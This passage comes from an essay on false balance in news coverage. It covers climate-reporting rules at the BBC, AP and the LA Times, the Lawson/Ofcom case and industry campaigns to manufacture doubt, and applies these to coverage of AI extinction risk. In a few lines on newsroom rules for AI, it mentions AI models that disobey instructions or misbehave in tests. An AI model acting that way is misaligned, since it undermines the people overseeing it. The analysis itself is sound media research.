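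Settling the matter would require a study that collects only stories about catastrophic risk and records whether each one presents the risk as a debate, passes on a warning or promotes a product. Allaham and colleagues didn't do this or code for false balance, and Nielsen cites no study that did. When Allaham and colleagues reviewed earlier research, they found that it mostly mapped the topics and tone of AI news and rarely focused on risks.

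### Why false balance is hard to count in AI news

To call an article falsely balanced, a coder needs a benchmark, meaning an agreed account of what the evidence shows or what experts say. Coders could use the IPCC's account for the cause of global warming, but in a study of coverage of extinction by AI, the result would depend on which benchmark the coders chose. This is a bigger obstacle than labour, because software can now sort thousands of articles at little cost.

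Suppose a researcher collects 100 articles about whether AI could wipe out humanity and finds that 50 give the warning and the doubts equal weight, 30 emphasise the warning and 20 emphasise the doubts.

| Benchmark the coder adopts | Accurate | Falsely balanced | Wrong emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most experts consider the danger serious | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Most experts consider the danger negligible | 20 | 50 | 30 |
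| Experts are divided | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Shakeel Hashim, who thinks the press is too dismissive, and Weiss-Blatt, who thinks it is too alarmed, could each use this sample to show that at least 70 percent of coverage is wrong. Someone who thinks experts are divided would find no false balance in it.

Surveys of AI researchers are hard to use as the benchmark because their questions about extinction ask for probabilities. A researcher who puts the chance at 10 percent thinks extinction probably won't happen but also thinks the danger is enormous. The headlines "experts fear extinction" and "experts think extinction unlikely" would both describe that researcher correctly. Researchers coding climate coverage rarely faced this difficulty, because whether people are warming the planet is much closer to a yes-or-no question.

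The benchmark also has to match the date of the article. Boykoff and Boykoff credited newspapers in 1988 and 1989 with reflecting the science because they emphasised the human contribution, although the IPCC didn't find a discernible human influence until 1995. Climate science changed slowly enough that a benchmark that was off by a few years would affect only part of their sample. An AI story from early 2023 could look wrong a year later because a new model had come out, even if the reporter had correctly described the evidence available then.

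Researchers could still code claims separately, as Brüggemann and Engesser did for climate. They could check what an article says about a model's abilities against test results, and what it says about a model's misbehaviour against the published experiment. For the claim that people could lose control of AI, they could record whom the article quotes, whether it names their employers, what evidence it gives and whether it says how many experts share each view, without judging the claim's accuracy. That would measure how often AI coverage presents a debate, and how often it gives readers enough information to judge that debate for themselves.

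## Newsroom rules that ended debate-style climate coverage

Balanced stories about the cause of global warming had become rare in leading American newspapers by 2006. The best-known newsroom rules against them date from 2011 to 2019, so they can't have caused most of that change. The rules mattered more in live interviews, letters pages and reader comments, where old habits lasted longer. Editors writing the rules also had to decide which disagreements about climate they still wanted to air, as will anyone drafting rules for AI coverage.

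### The BBC Trust's review

In 2010 the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the BBC for licence fee payers, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to assess the corporation's science coverage as the third in a routine series of impartiality reviews. According to the *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011), Jones thought the coverage very good overall but found that programme-makers sometimes applied the impartiality rules too rigidly, and climate was one of his main examples.

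BBC executives had already accepted in 2008 that it made sense to focus on the consensus, but Jones doubted that the message had reached everyone. In 2010 the current affairs programme Panorama introduced a climate episode by asking whether anyone still believed the claims. That year an inquiry into the emails stolen from the University of East Anglia found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty. But when Newsnight covered the findings, a prominent climate change denier spoke first, last and for longest.

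The Trust agreed with Jones that programmes shouldn't give opinion the same weight as evidence. It hoped to achieve this through the principle of "due weight" in the BBC's 2010 guidelines, which allows a minority view to be heard without equal time. The Trust didn't want critics excluded, and Jones thought even the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a think tank that casts doubt on human-caused warming, should have a voice on policy. He also rejected exempting science from the impartiality rules, because opponents could then say the BBC had refused to accept criticism.

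Senior staff disagreed about this. Helen Boaden, the director of BBC News, wanted the same criteria for science as for politics and sport. Jana Bennett, a former head of science, worried that audiences used to balance would assume every scientific view deserved the same weight. In March 2014 Jones publicly complained that BBC News was still making the same mistakes, as Ponsford (2014) reported in *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’*.

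### Letters and labels in American newsrooms

The Los Angeles Times' policy became public almost by accident in October 2013, when its letters editor, Paul Thornton, mentioned it in a short introduction to an article about health insurance. He wrote that the paper didn't print letters with an untrue basis, such as those saying there was no sign that humans had caused climate change. Conservative bloggers were furious. In his reply, *On letters from climate-change deniers* (2013), Thornton admitted that he was no scientist and had to rely on experts. The IPCC had just said it was 95 percent certain that people were driving global warming.

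Thornton's rule was narrower than the reaction to it suggested. The claim that "there's no sign" of human-caused climate change is false, because there is plenty of evidence. A letter arguing that the evidence falls short of proof would be harder to reject, since the IPCC left some doubt, and Thornton didn't explain how he would handle one. Sceptics told The Washington Times (2013) that on the surface they had no problem with the policy, because nobody of substance denies that people affect the climate. Other newspapers were slower to act. *Climate Denial Letters In Top US Newspapers* (2013), from the liberal watchdog Media Matters, counted 14 letters denying man-made climate change that year in four other large papers.

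In September 2015 the Associated Press changed its stylebook, which many other newsrooms use. Reporters were to avoid both "skeptics" and "deniers" and write "climate change doubters" or "those who reject mainstream climate science", according to the staff memo Colford published in *An addition to AP Stylebook entry on global warming*. Scientists who debunk claims about ESP and the like had complained that people who ignored evidence were taking over the word "skeptic", while people called "deniers" said the term sounded like "Holocaust denier". An open letter from scientists in December 2014 may have prompted the change, according to Physics Today's *Associated Press stops using climate “skeptic” and “denier”* (2015).

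Climate reporters disagreed about whether to adopt AP's new terms, as Inside Climate News found in *AP Styles ‘Deniers’ into ‘Doubters,’ Creating Newsroom Skeptics*. "Doubter" doesn't fit some of these people, who are quite certain that the warming is natural. The rest of AP's entry was more useful because it gave reporters an account of where opinion lay, with the world's scientific organisations and more than 90 percent of the peer-reviewed literature on one side and only a few climate scientists on the other.

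### Nigel Lawson on the Today programme

On 10 August 2017, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, Today, ran five interviews on climate change because Al Gore had a new film out. One guest was Nigel Lawson, a former British finance minister who chaired the Global Warming Policy Foundation. Producers wanted him to answer Gore's claim that renewable energy now made economic sense.

Lawson talked about subsidies, but he also said that all the experts agreed extreme weather had not increased, and that the IPCC conceded this. He added that, according to official figures, the average world temperature had declined slightly over the previous ten years. These claims were false. The presenter, Justin Webb, answered the point about extreme weather by describing what Gore had told him. After the temperature claim, he said this was "an argument on both sides" and went back to solar power.

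The BBC's *Today* programme had already put Lawson on air in February 2014, with the leading climate scientist Sir Brian Hoskins. The BBC later accepted that it had given a misleading impression of the evidence, as Pidcock (2014) reported in *BBC upholds complaint over Today Programme Nigel Lawson interview*. In 2017 the programme's producers therefore chose not to pair him with a scientist. This avoided presenting the two as equals, but it also meant that the person best able to correct him was absent.

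The next morning the programme examined some of the disputed claims. In October the BBC's complaints unit ruled that Webb should have challenged Lawson, according to BBC News' *BBC wrong to not challenge climate sceptic Lord Lawson*. The unit's published finding first called Lawson's two statements on the science "at the least, contestable", and the BBC changed this to "wrong" only in January 2018. One complainant, Ward (2017), of the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, wrote that he was glad to have won but dissatisfied with the BBC's proposed action.

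Two complainants took the case to Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator. Its decision, published in the *Broadcast and On Demand Bulletin* (2018), dealt with Lawson's claims separately. Ofcom found his statements on energy costs and subsidies acceptably accurate. The BBC's environment analyst had concluded that Gore was right about subsidies worldwide and Lawson was right about those in Britain.

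Ofcom found that the discussion of the science breached Rule 5.1, which requires news to be duly accurate. Lawson's statements were false, and nobody challenged them adequately during the programme. Webb's introduction also did not tell listeners that Lawson's view of the science went against the weight of scientific opinion. The BBC argued that Lawson had strayed from the agreed subject. Ofcom replied that his views were well known, so the producers should have expected this and prepared the presenter.

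Ofcom found that the BBC had not broken a separate rule on correcting mistakes, but it was dissatisfied with the timing. The correction aired at 6.50 in the morning, whereas the interview had begun after 8.30, so many listeners who heard the false claims probably missed it. Ofcom never objected to Lawson's presence. It left the choice of guests to the BBC and asked for accuracy and a proper introduction.

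### The BBC's guidance and the stricter rules of 2019

Five months after the ruling, the BBC's director of news, Fran Unsworth, offered all editorial staff an hour's training and directed them to a four-page crib sheet. Hickman (2018) published the sheet's main passages in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. In them, the BBC admitted that it got climate coverage wrong "too often" and told journalists that they didn't need a denier for balance, just as they wouldn't invite someone to deny that Manchester United had won 2-0 last Saturday.

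The guidance still didn't ban anyone. A knowledgeable interviewer might sometimes question a denier, and sceptics could debate government policy, or how fast and how severe climate change would be. Journalists had to make clear which organisation a guest represented, whether the guest had scientific authority and, potentially, who paid for the organisation's work.

In December 2018, Chuck Todd of NBC opened an hour-long special episode on climate by telling viewers that the programme wouldn't debate whether climate change existed or give time to deniers. "The science is settled, even if political opinion is not," he said (NBC News, *Special Edition of “Meet the Press with Chuck Todd”*, 2018). His guests included a climate scientist and politicians from both parties. NBC wouldn't tell Gizmodo whether this was a standing rule or a decision about one episode.

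Owen (2019) reported for Nieman Lab that in May 2019 the Guardian began to prefer "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" to "climate change" and "global heating" to "global warming", though it didn't ban the old terms. It also replaced "climate skeptic" with "climate science denier", although the AP had told its reporters to avoid a similar label. The Guardian's editor-in-chief, Katharine Viner, thought "climate change" sounded too gentle for what scientists were describing.

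That September, the Australian edition of The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, adopted the strictest rule. Its editor, Misha Ketchell, announced in *Climate change deniers are dangerous* (2019) that moderators would remove comments by climate deniers and sceptics and lock their accounts. He had previously relied on other readers to rebut such comments, which led to endless arguments.

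| Kind of rule | Main example | What editors rule out | What they still allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equal billing | BBC, 2011 and 2018 | Treating a denier as the natural counterpart of a climate scientist | Dissent on policy, and on the speed and size of the effects |
| No false claims of fact | Los Angeles Times, 2013 | Letters saying there is no sign of human influence | Argument about what the evidence means for society |
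| Labelling of speakers | AP, 2015 | Misleading or loaded names for people who reject the science | Quoting anyone, under a suitable description |
| Exclusion | The Conversation, 2019 | Comments and accounts of deniers and sceptics | Other comments, under the site's usual standards |

Most of these rules therefore covered a small part of the subject. The Conversation's rule was the exception because Ketchell included sceptics without defining the term, so a strict moderator could have used it against a reader who accepted human-caused warming but expected mild effects.

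The BBC's history shows how little a written rule can do by itself. The corporation recognised the consensus in 2008 and accepted Jones's criticism in 2011, then broke its own standards with the same guest on the same programme in 2014 and 2017. Other rules described what editors were already doing. Thornton was explaining an existing practice, and Ketchell called his own ban a "minor adjustment" in a follow-up in The Conversation, *There's a good reason we're moderating climate change deniers*.

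### Objections to the rules

Excluding sceptics may make them, and others who share their doubts, more distrustful. Bret Stephens, a New York Times columnist, wrote in 2017 that claiming total certainty about the science gives people reason to doubt it whenever a claim proves wrong, and that treating sceptics as imbeciles converts few of them. More than 100 climate experts replied that scientists don't claim total certainty, and that uncertainty means the outcome could be worse as well as better. Physics Today's *Climate-consensus advocates ignore a whopper of a false-balance proposal* (2017) describes the exchange.

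Stephens's warning applies better to The Conversation's ban than to the BBC's guidance. The Australian senator Eric Abetz said Hitler, Stalin and Mao would be proud of the ban, according to SBS's *Liberal senator likens website's climate denier ban to Nazi Germany*. The comparison is absurd, but Jones had noticed in 2011 that many deniers see themselves as successors to Galileo, and locking their accounts fits that view of themselves. Ketchell answered that newspapers have always picked a dozen letters from a sackful and that sceptics can speak elsewhere. This is a good reply to the charge of censorship, but it doesn't address distrust, because people who lose their accounts may trust the site less even if they can post somewhere else.

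Another objection is that editors aren't scientists and can't know when a debate is over. John Bridcut, who had written an earlier report on BBC impartiality, told Jones that the BBC shouldn't close down an argument while intelligent and articulate opponents remained. That test is far too generous, since someone articulate can be found to defend almost any theory. But outsiders are sometimes right. Jones and Boaden discussed the Australian scientists who blamed stomach ulcers on bacteria. News organisations ignored them, and they later won a Nobel Prize. They had evidence, so an editor who weighed evidence instead of only counting experts would have had a reason to report their work.

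Rules can also turn into advocacy. Ketchell justified his ban partly by saying that arguments with deniers stall action, and he announced at the same time that his site had joined Covering Climate Now. Muller (2020), *Media 'impartiality' on climate change is ethically misguided and downright dangerous*, defends following the evidence but concedes that the decision was dramatic and even shocking by conventional media ethics.

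The Guardian's vocabulary raises the same problem. The Conversation's article on the change, *Climate sceptic or climate denier?*, defended "crisis" by arguing that scientists agree about it almost as much as they agree about climate change itself. According to a media psychologist writing in The Conversation in 2020, when a listener complained that Webb had called the climate emergency "a matter of opinion", the BBC's complaints office replied that the existence of an emergency was the subject of some debate. The BBC had the better argument, because "emergency" combines a finding about warming with a judgement about how urgently people should act. Stephen Schneider had drawn that distinction for Congress in 1989.

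Caution about dissenters doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Hickman's outlet, Carbon Brief, asked the climatologist Ed Hawkins to check the BBC's crib sheet. Hawkins welcomed it, but disputed its suggestion that scientists agreed 2°C of warming would be "irreversible". Journalists who followed the guidance could have repeated that overstatement.

### When the contrarian claims came from the US government

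On 29 July 2025 the US Department of Energy released a 141-page report by five researchers who had long questioned mainstream climate science. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited it the same day in proposing to repeal the endangerment finding, the 2009 ruling that is the legal basis for US limits on greenhouse gases. One of the five, the physicist Steven Koonin, had called for a formal adversarial review of climate science in 2017.

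A ban on deniers would not have helped editors. They could hardly ignore a government document that might lead to the removal of climate regulations, and in the Department of Energy's announcement the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called climate change real but "not the greatest threat facing humanity". According to SEJ's *DOE Climate ‘Endangerment’ Report Sparks Stormy Retort*, the researchers argued that climate models tend to overestimate warming, that most extreme weather in the United States shows no long-term trend and that warming might do less economic damage than people believe. The BBC's guidance allows dissent about the size of effects, so reporters had to check these claims one at a time.

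Scientists cited in the US Energy Department's climate report told the news agency AFP that the report misused their research. AFP stated the conclusion as fact in its headline, *US Energy Department misrepresents climate science in new report* (2025), and told readers that two of the five researchers who wrote the report had past links to the Heartland Institute. E&E News' *DOE reframes climate consensus as a debate* described the report's claims as contrarian and said the report often distorted the consensus view. The outlet's later, more detailed examination, *How a major DOE report hides the whole truth on climate change*, found outdated studies and selective quotation of mainstream research.

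The Associated Press surveyed scientists about the report and the EPA's proposal, and 53 of 64 criticised the quality of the documents, according to *Takeaways from scientists on the Trump administration's work on climate change*, an AP story reprinted by MarketBeat. AP reporters also sent questions to Roger Pielke Jr., a critic of climate journalism, who published his answers in *The Climate Beat Goes On*. The survey resembles Sharon Dunwoody's weight-of-experts reporting, though scientists who answer a reporter's questions may not be typical of their field.

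Longer checks of the Energy Department's climate report followed. Carbon Brief counted at least 100 false or misleading statements in it, with help from dozens of climate scientists. In September, more than 85 scientists published a critique that ran over 450 pages, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Scientists Assail Energy Department Climate Report as Flawed* (2025). The EPA repealed the endangerment finding in 2026 but left the report out of its final rule, citing some commenters' concerns, according to SEJ's *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal*.

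So accuracy and labelling held up well at these outlets, but they are mostly news agencies and specialist publications and don't represent television or the partisan press. The Trump administration was also planning public debates on climate science, according to Environmental Health News' *Trump administration escalates push to discredit mainstream climate science*. A government debate would be news, so reporters would have to cover a two-sided contest they hadn't arranged.

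### Rules for covering AI

Many newsroom policies on AI are about how staff use it. The AP lets staff experiment with ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content, and Wired won't publish text that AI has written or edited. Such rules don't help a reporter decide how to cover a warning that AI could cause extinction. In May 2026 The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* reported that journalism organisations had issued no consistent standards for using AI or covering it. The Society of Professional Journalists was revising its code of ethics for the first time since 2014. Individual outlets can still set their own rules, as Transformer has.

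Reporters disagree about what a shared standard should contain. Jasmine Sun told The Objective that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes his prediction that half of white-collar jobs will disappear by 2030, though he may be wrong. Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the industry, said that AI companies have an incentive to mislead reporters. A rule could accommodate both views by requiring reporters to ask what supports a prediction rather than guess whether the executive making it is sincere. It could also require a source with no stake in the product. The Objective cites a study of three leading American newspapers that found that coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools.

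Newsrooms could adopt the climate rules on labelling almost unchanged for AI coverage. The BBC's wording about organisations, funding and scientific authority fits both a safety researcher with a grant from a worried donor and a Google executive who thinks the danger is exaggerated. The AP's care about what to call people is also useful, because a reporter who calls one expert a "doomer" or another a "denier" tells readers whom to believe before giving them any evidence.

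A rule against false claims of fact would work for things that have already happened. An editor could refuse a letter claiming that no AI model has ever disobeyed an instruction in a test, or that scientists have proved AI will kill everyone. The editor should still be willing to print letters from people who rate the danger very high or very low, if they present this as their own judgement.

Ending equal space for opposing views takes more care. The BBC could treat climate change as settled, like a football result, because it accepted the IPCC as the referee. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, but before an editor could drop the opposing view from a story about extinction, that panel or another credible assessment would need to reach a firm conclusion on extinction. An editor could already drop it from a story making a narrower claim, such as that current models sometimes misbehave.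 Barring either side from coverage altogether would be indefensible, since it would mean excluding Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of extinction, or Yann LeCun, who rejects those warnings.

The Lawson case also shows why producers should prepare presenters for contentious claims made in passing. An AI executive invited to discuss a new product might say that the technology has a one in five chance of ending humanity, or that such fears are science fiction. AI executives have been making remarks like these since 2023, so producers should expect them. The presenter should have a follow-up question ready about the evidence, and should tell listeners that other experts disagree and that the guest owns shares in the company.

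## How doubt about climate science was manufactured

Many reporters quoted a sceptic in every climate story out of habit, and some companies planned to exploit this. Internal papers from the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, many of them made public through lawsuits or leaks, describe efforts to make well-supported findings look doubtful. Manufactured doubt is a deliberate, usually concealed effort by an interested party to make a finding look less certain than that party's own experts believe it is. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) gives other examples, including asbestos companies and America's National Football League, which obscured the link between the sport and brain disease.

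The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made the subject widely known with *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They followed a few prominent physicists who disputed the evidence on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and then global warming. One of them, Frederick Seitz, had overseen a medical research programme for the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds before he became a leading critic of the IPCC. Oreskes and Conway argue that money motivated these men less than the fear that governments would use environmental problems as a reason to control the economy.

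### The tobacco method

After meeting at the Plaza Hotel in December 1953, the cigarette executives turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, as Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* recounts. Ordinary advertising wouldn't help much, because people could see why a cigarette company would defend cigarettes. The firm proposed a body that would appear to sponsor research into smoking, and the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

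Tobacco companies refused to accept any finding against cigarettes as settled, but they didn't have to prove that smoking was safe. SourceWatch's *Roper Proposal* describes a 1972 memo in which Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, summed up the strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

The tobacco industry also paid friendly experts. Some of the money went to scientists who doubted that smoking caused cancer. Some went to research on the basic causes of cancer, which could be sound and still draw attention away from cigarettes. In 1978 the mathematician Theodore Sterling published an article arguing that the focus on smoking had diverted attention from toxic substances at work. The article didn't mention his financial ties to the industry.

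The tobacco industry was already making its standard call for more research in 1954, when an American Cancer Society study found that regular smokers died at about the same rate as non-smokers five years older. Little, the director of the industry's committee, responded by calling for "greatly extended, amplified and diversified basic research", according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Covering Cancer?*. This was defensible at the time, since Cameron, of the Cancer Society, wasn't yet convinced that heavy smoking made people more susceptible to cancer in general. But the industry kept giving the same answer even after growing evidence had made it indefensible.

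Finally, the companies appealed to reporters' sense of fairness by insisting that every story had two sides. An edited draft of the committee's first public announcement shows how carefully they built up their own side. The editors cut "unquestioned" from "unquestioned professional standing" in the description of the researchers who had linked smoking to cancer, and changed the description of the doubters to "eminent doctors and researchers". Because there were only a handful of doubters, the editors wrote "many" instead of giving the number.

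In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had spent 50 years defrauding the public.

### "Doubt is our product"

The most famous sentence in the tobacco papers comes from "Smoking and Health Proposal", a nine-page Brown & Williamson document from 1969. Some writers credit the document to other companies, perhaps because Brown & Williamson later merged with R.J. Reynolds, a merger mentioned in the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* traces the document to the Brown & Williamson collection (pages 690010951 to 690010959), which is part of an archive of 14 million tobacco documents at the UCSF Library in San Francisco.

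Nobody knows for certain who wrote the document. SourceWatch guesses that it was Robert Pittman, a marketing supervisor, because a memo filed beside it shows that John Burgard, an executive vice president, had ordered the project.

The Brown & Williamson document proposed cigarette advertisements that would include text about smoking and disease, and the company later tested such advertisements for Kool on focus groups. The writer called doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy, after which the company could tell people "the real facts about smoking and health". The writer may therefore have sincerely believed that cigarettes had been treated unfairly. The document proves that Brown & Williamson wanted to create a controversy, but not that the writer knew the medical findings were right.

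### What Exxon's scientists expected

The evidence of private knowledge is stronger for climate. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal company documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by the company's scientists, and found 16 temperature projections reported between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, usually with outside researchers.

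Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the warming that followed, first over time and then relative to the change in greenhouse gases and other influences on climate. The second comparison matters because a good climate model can still give a bad forecast if its users misjudge how much fossil fuel people will burn. A projection counted as accurate if it matched the observed warming within the margin of error.

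| Measure | Result for Exxon's projections |
|---|---|
| Share of projections that were accurate | 63 to 83% |
| Average projected warming | 0.20°C per decade, plus or minus 0.04 |
| Average skill score (0% is no better than assuming no warming, 100% is perfect) | 67 to 75% |
| When human-caused warming would become detectable | 2000, give or take five years |

Independent scientists' projections from the same era gave about the same rate of warming as Exxon's and had similar skill. In 1995, the IPCC announced a discernible human influence on the climate, at the early end of the range of dates that Exxon's scientists expected.

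The accuracy of Exxon's forecasts shows that the company's scientists understood the problem about as well as anyone else did. It doesn't show that executives were certain of the forecasts, since nobody at Exxon could know in 1985 that they would turn out so well. Five of the twelve documents containing projections were published papers, so the company didn't keep all of the work secret. But in public the company exaggerated the uncertainties and disparaged climate models of the kind its own scientists were using. In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Supran quoted an Exxon plan from 1988–89 to "emphasize the uncertainty" in conclusions about the greenhouse effect.

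Supran and Oreskes disclose in their paper that they have given expert help in some of the lawsuits against oil companies. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* quotes ExxonMobil's reply that its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists. The study's findings largely support this, which makes the company's public statements harder to excuse, because its advertisements should have kept pace with that understanding.

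### The coalition's primer

In December 1995, just after the IPCC's new finding, Lenny Bernstein of Mobil drafted an introduction to climate science for members of the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed limits on greenhouse gases. He wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect, and for the potential impact of human emissions on climate, was "well established and cannot be denied". He also reviewed the "contrarian theories" of sceptics such as Patrick Michaels and Richard Lindzen, and concluded that they raised interesting questions but offered no convincing argument against the standard account.

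According to Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer*, the coalition's own bulletin that month cited both men and promoted the idea that the warming was natural. Before making the primer public, members cut the five pages on the sceptics and Bernstein's statement about what was well established. The draft came to light years later in lawsuits brought by car dealers.

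In his draft, Bernstein accepted that emissions could change the climate, which left room for honest doubt about how much they already had, and he pointed out the remaining uncertainties. The draft is therefore less of a confession than people sometimes claim. The coalition was at fault for promoting particular theories after its own expert had explained why they were unconvincing.

The following year the coalition accused the IPCC itself of misconduct. Physics Today reported in August 1996 that someone had sent reporters and members of Congress a nine-page coalition analysis alleging "scientific cleansing" by the panel. The coalition had compared an October 1995 draft of the chapter on human influence with the published version, and complained that editors had removed passages expressing serious doubt. Three weeks after a coalition report on the subject, Seitz made the same charge in the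 Wall Street Journal under the headline "A Major Deception on Global Warming". The IPCC's chairman and others denied it, and an article archived by Global Policy Forum described their denials as credible.

Edwards and Schneider explain in *The 1995 IPCC Report* that the American government had officially justified its opposition to binding emissions targets by citing scientific uncertainty. A firmer IPCC report threatened that position. The attack on the report failed in the short run, because on 17 July 1996 the United States announced it would support a binding target.

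### A plan to put "balance" in the news

In April 1998, four months after governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute (API) sent colleagues a draft plan for changing how Americans saw climate science. His team included people from Exxon, Chevron and the Southern Company, an electric utility, as well as several conservative think tanks. In the *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998), they wrote that "victory" would be achieved when ordinary citizens and the media recognised uncertainties in the science and media coverage reflected "balance".

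The planners wanted balanced coverage because they thought they were losing it. They quoted an environmental campaigner, Tom Wathen, who had written after Kyoto that most stories no longer presented global warming as a theory on which reasonable scientists could differ. Many television reports were still balanced, so Wathen was too optimistic, but the planners believed him. They also had a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans". After hearing that some scientists saw too little evidence of a long-term human effect on climate, 58 percent said they were more likely to oppose the Kyoto treaty.

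Walker's team proposed to recruit and train five "independent" scientists who had not been prominent in the climate debate, to join the sceptics already speaking out. They would brief science writers in the 20 largest media markets and appear on talk radio. Newspapers would receive a steady supply of opinion columns and letters by scientists. The team also hoped to persuade a well-known television journalist to examine the science behind Kyoto. It budgeted $600,000 for the media work, not counting advertisements.

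Five people could influence the press of a whole country because a debate-style story needs only one speaker on each side, and the same speaker can appear in hundreds of stories. The IPCC could call on thousands of researchers without getting any more room in such a story. This made the norm of balance very useful to the industry, which didn't have to persuade many scientists because reporters would make a few look like half the profession.

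The plan leaked almost at once, and a member of Congress attacked it in the House on 27 April, according to the Congressional Record (1998). The draft Walker had sent out still needed funding, so its budgets and targets show what the team wanted to do but don't prove that anyone did it.

### Luntz's window of opportunity

Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, gave his party similar advice in a memo that became public around 2002. He wrote that the scientific debate was closing against Republicans but was "not yet closed", according to a Guardian report reposted in CorpWatch's *USA: Memo Exposes Bush's New Greenwash Strategy*. He argued that voters believed scientists had no consensus and that these voters would change their views if they learned otherwise, so Republicans should keep "the lack of scientific certainty" at the centre of the argument. He also preferred "climate change" to "global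 warming" because it sounded less frightening, and the Guardian later gave a similar reason for moving away from "climate change".

Luntz confirmed in a 2006 Frontline interview, *Frank Luntz*, that the words were his, but said he had written them mainly in 1997 and 1998, when the science was uncertain. That can't be true of the whole memo, because it discusses a decision about arsenic in drinking water that President Bush made in November 2001. By then the IPCC had called human activity the "likely" cause of most recent warming. Luntz told Frontline that he would no longer include the passage. In 2019 he told Senate Democrats that the effects of climate change were real, according to The New Republic's *Reformed Climate Deniers Don't Deserve Redemption*.

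### Telling manufactured doubt from honest doubt

Climatologists who said in 1992 that they couldn't yet detect a human effect on the climate were also expressing doubt, and they were right to. The documents suggest four ways to distinguish the climatologists' doubt from the industry's.

| Sign of manufactured doubt | Example from the climate papers | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
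| Private knowledge contradicts public statements | The coalition promoted sceptics whose theories its own expert had found unconvincing | Experts inside an organisation may disagree |
| Funders stay out of sight | API's planners wanted a non-profit "educational foundation" staffed by people on loan from companies | Researchers with industry money may still be right |
| Doubt peaks before a policy decision | The planners scheduled public debates for August to October 1998, just before a UN climate meeting in Buenos Aires | Everyone lobbies before a decision |
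| Claims return after experts have refuted them | In 1998 the planners wrote that nobody knew for sure whether the climate was changing, though the IPCC had estimated the past century's warming in 1990 | The refutation may be weak |

Private knowledge that contradicts public claims is the strongest sign because it shows what people believed, while the other signs only give reasons for suspicion. It is also the hardest to find in time. Bernstein's draft reached the public more than a decade after he wrote it, so a reporter in 1996 had to rely on the funding, the timing and the record of repeated claims. Several of these together should have been enough to make a reporter look harder at a source, but not to call the source dishonest.

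Walker's team proposed to measure its success by tracking opinion polls, radio appearances and the percentage of articles that raised questions about climate science. None of these was a scientific result that could have shown the team to be wrong, though scientists with honest doubts can usually say what evidence would resolve them.

These tests apply to the organisers of a campaign and may not fit the people who speak for it. A scientist can sincerely doubt a finding while a company promotes that scientist for its own reasons. Reporters who established that a sceptic was sincere could still have helped create a false impression of how many scientists agreed.

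### What the campaigns don't explain

Some of the early uncertainty was real. In an internal report, Shell (1988) estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.3 to 3.3°C of warming, and noted that other gases could amplify it. A company could honestly cite such a range in public, as long as it didn't suggest that the warming might be zero.

Opponents of climate policy could also win without disputing the science. In July 1997, nine months before Walker sent out his plan, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from commitments. Walker's team admitted that opponents of Kyoto had argued mainly about cost. The team turned to the science partly because an argument about money made the United States look selfish.

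Politicians also influenced public opinion, including those who didn't take Luntz's advice. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage and found that changes in climate scepticism between 1986 and 2014 were associated with statements by party leaders, especially Democrats. They attribute this to a backlash among Republican voters, who heard Democrats championing the cause and concluded that it belonged to the other side. Because polls and news coverage could be correlated for other reasons, Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans, which provided some further evidence that the statements caused the change.

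Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how much news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but made no difference to their doubts about evolution. A general distrust of science wouldn't explain that difference. Tesler argues that conservatives picked up their climate doubts from political leaders. University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax* (2020) describes research showing that partisan voices came to dominate climate coverage over 30 years, which gave conservatives who followed the news plenty of opportunity to pick up those doubts.

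Party cues and manufactured doubt can't be fully separated, because Luntz was writing lines for politicians to use and Walker's team wanted to brief Congress. When a Republican senator called the science uncertain, voters may have been hearing both a party cue and an industry message. But Merkley and Stecula found that Democrats' speeches, which the industry didn't write, mattered more. So a newspaper that had stopped quoting sceptics could still have added to Republican doubts by accurately reporting that leading Democrats wanted action on climate change.

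## Whether doubt or alarm about AI is being manufactured

*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. People who want more regulation make the opposite accusation, that AI companies play down dangers as tobacco and oil companies did. Evidence that somebody spent money to spread a message does not prove either charge. In the climate case, companies made the science look weaker than their own experts thought it was, and usually hid their part in the campaign. The equivalent for alarm would be making AI look more dangerous than the people behind the campaign believe it is.

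### What 100 news articles show

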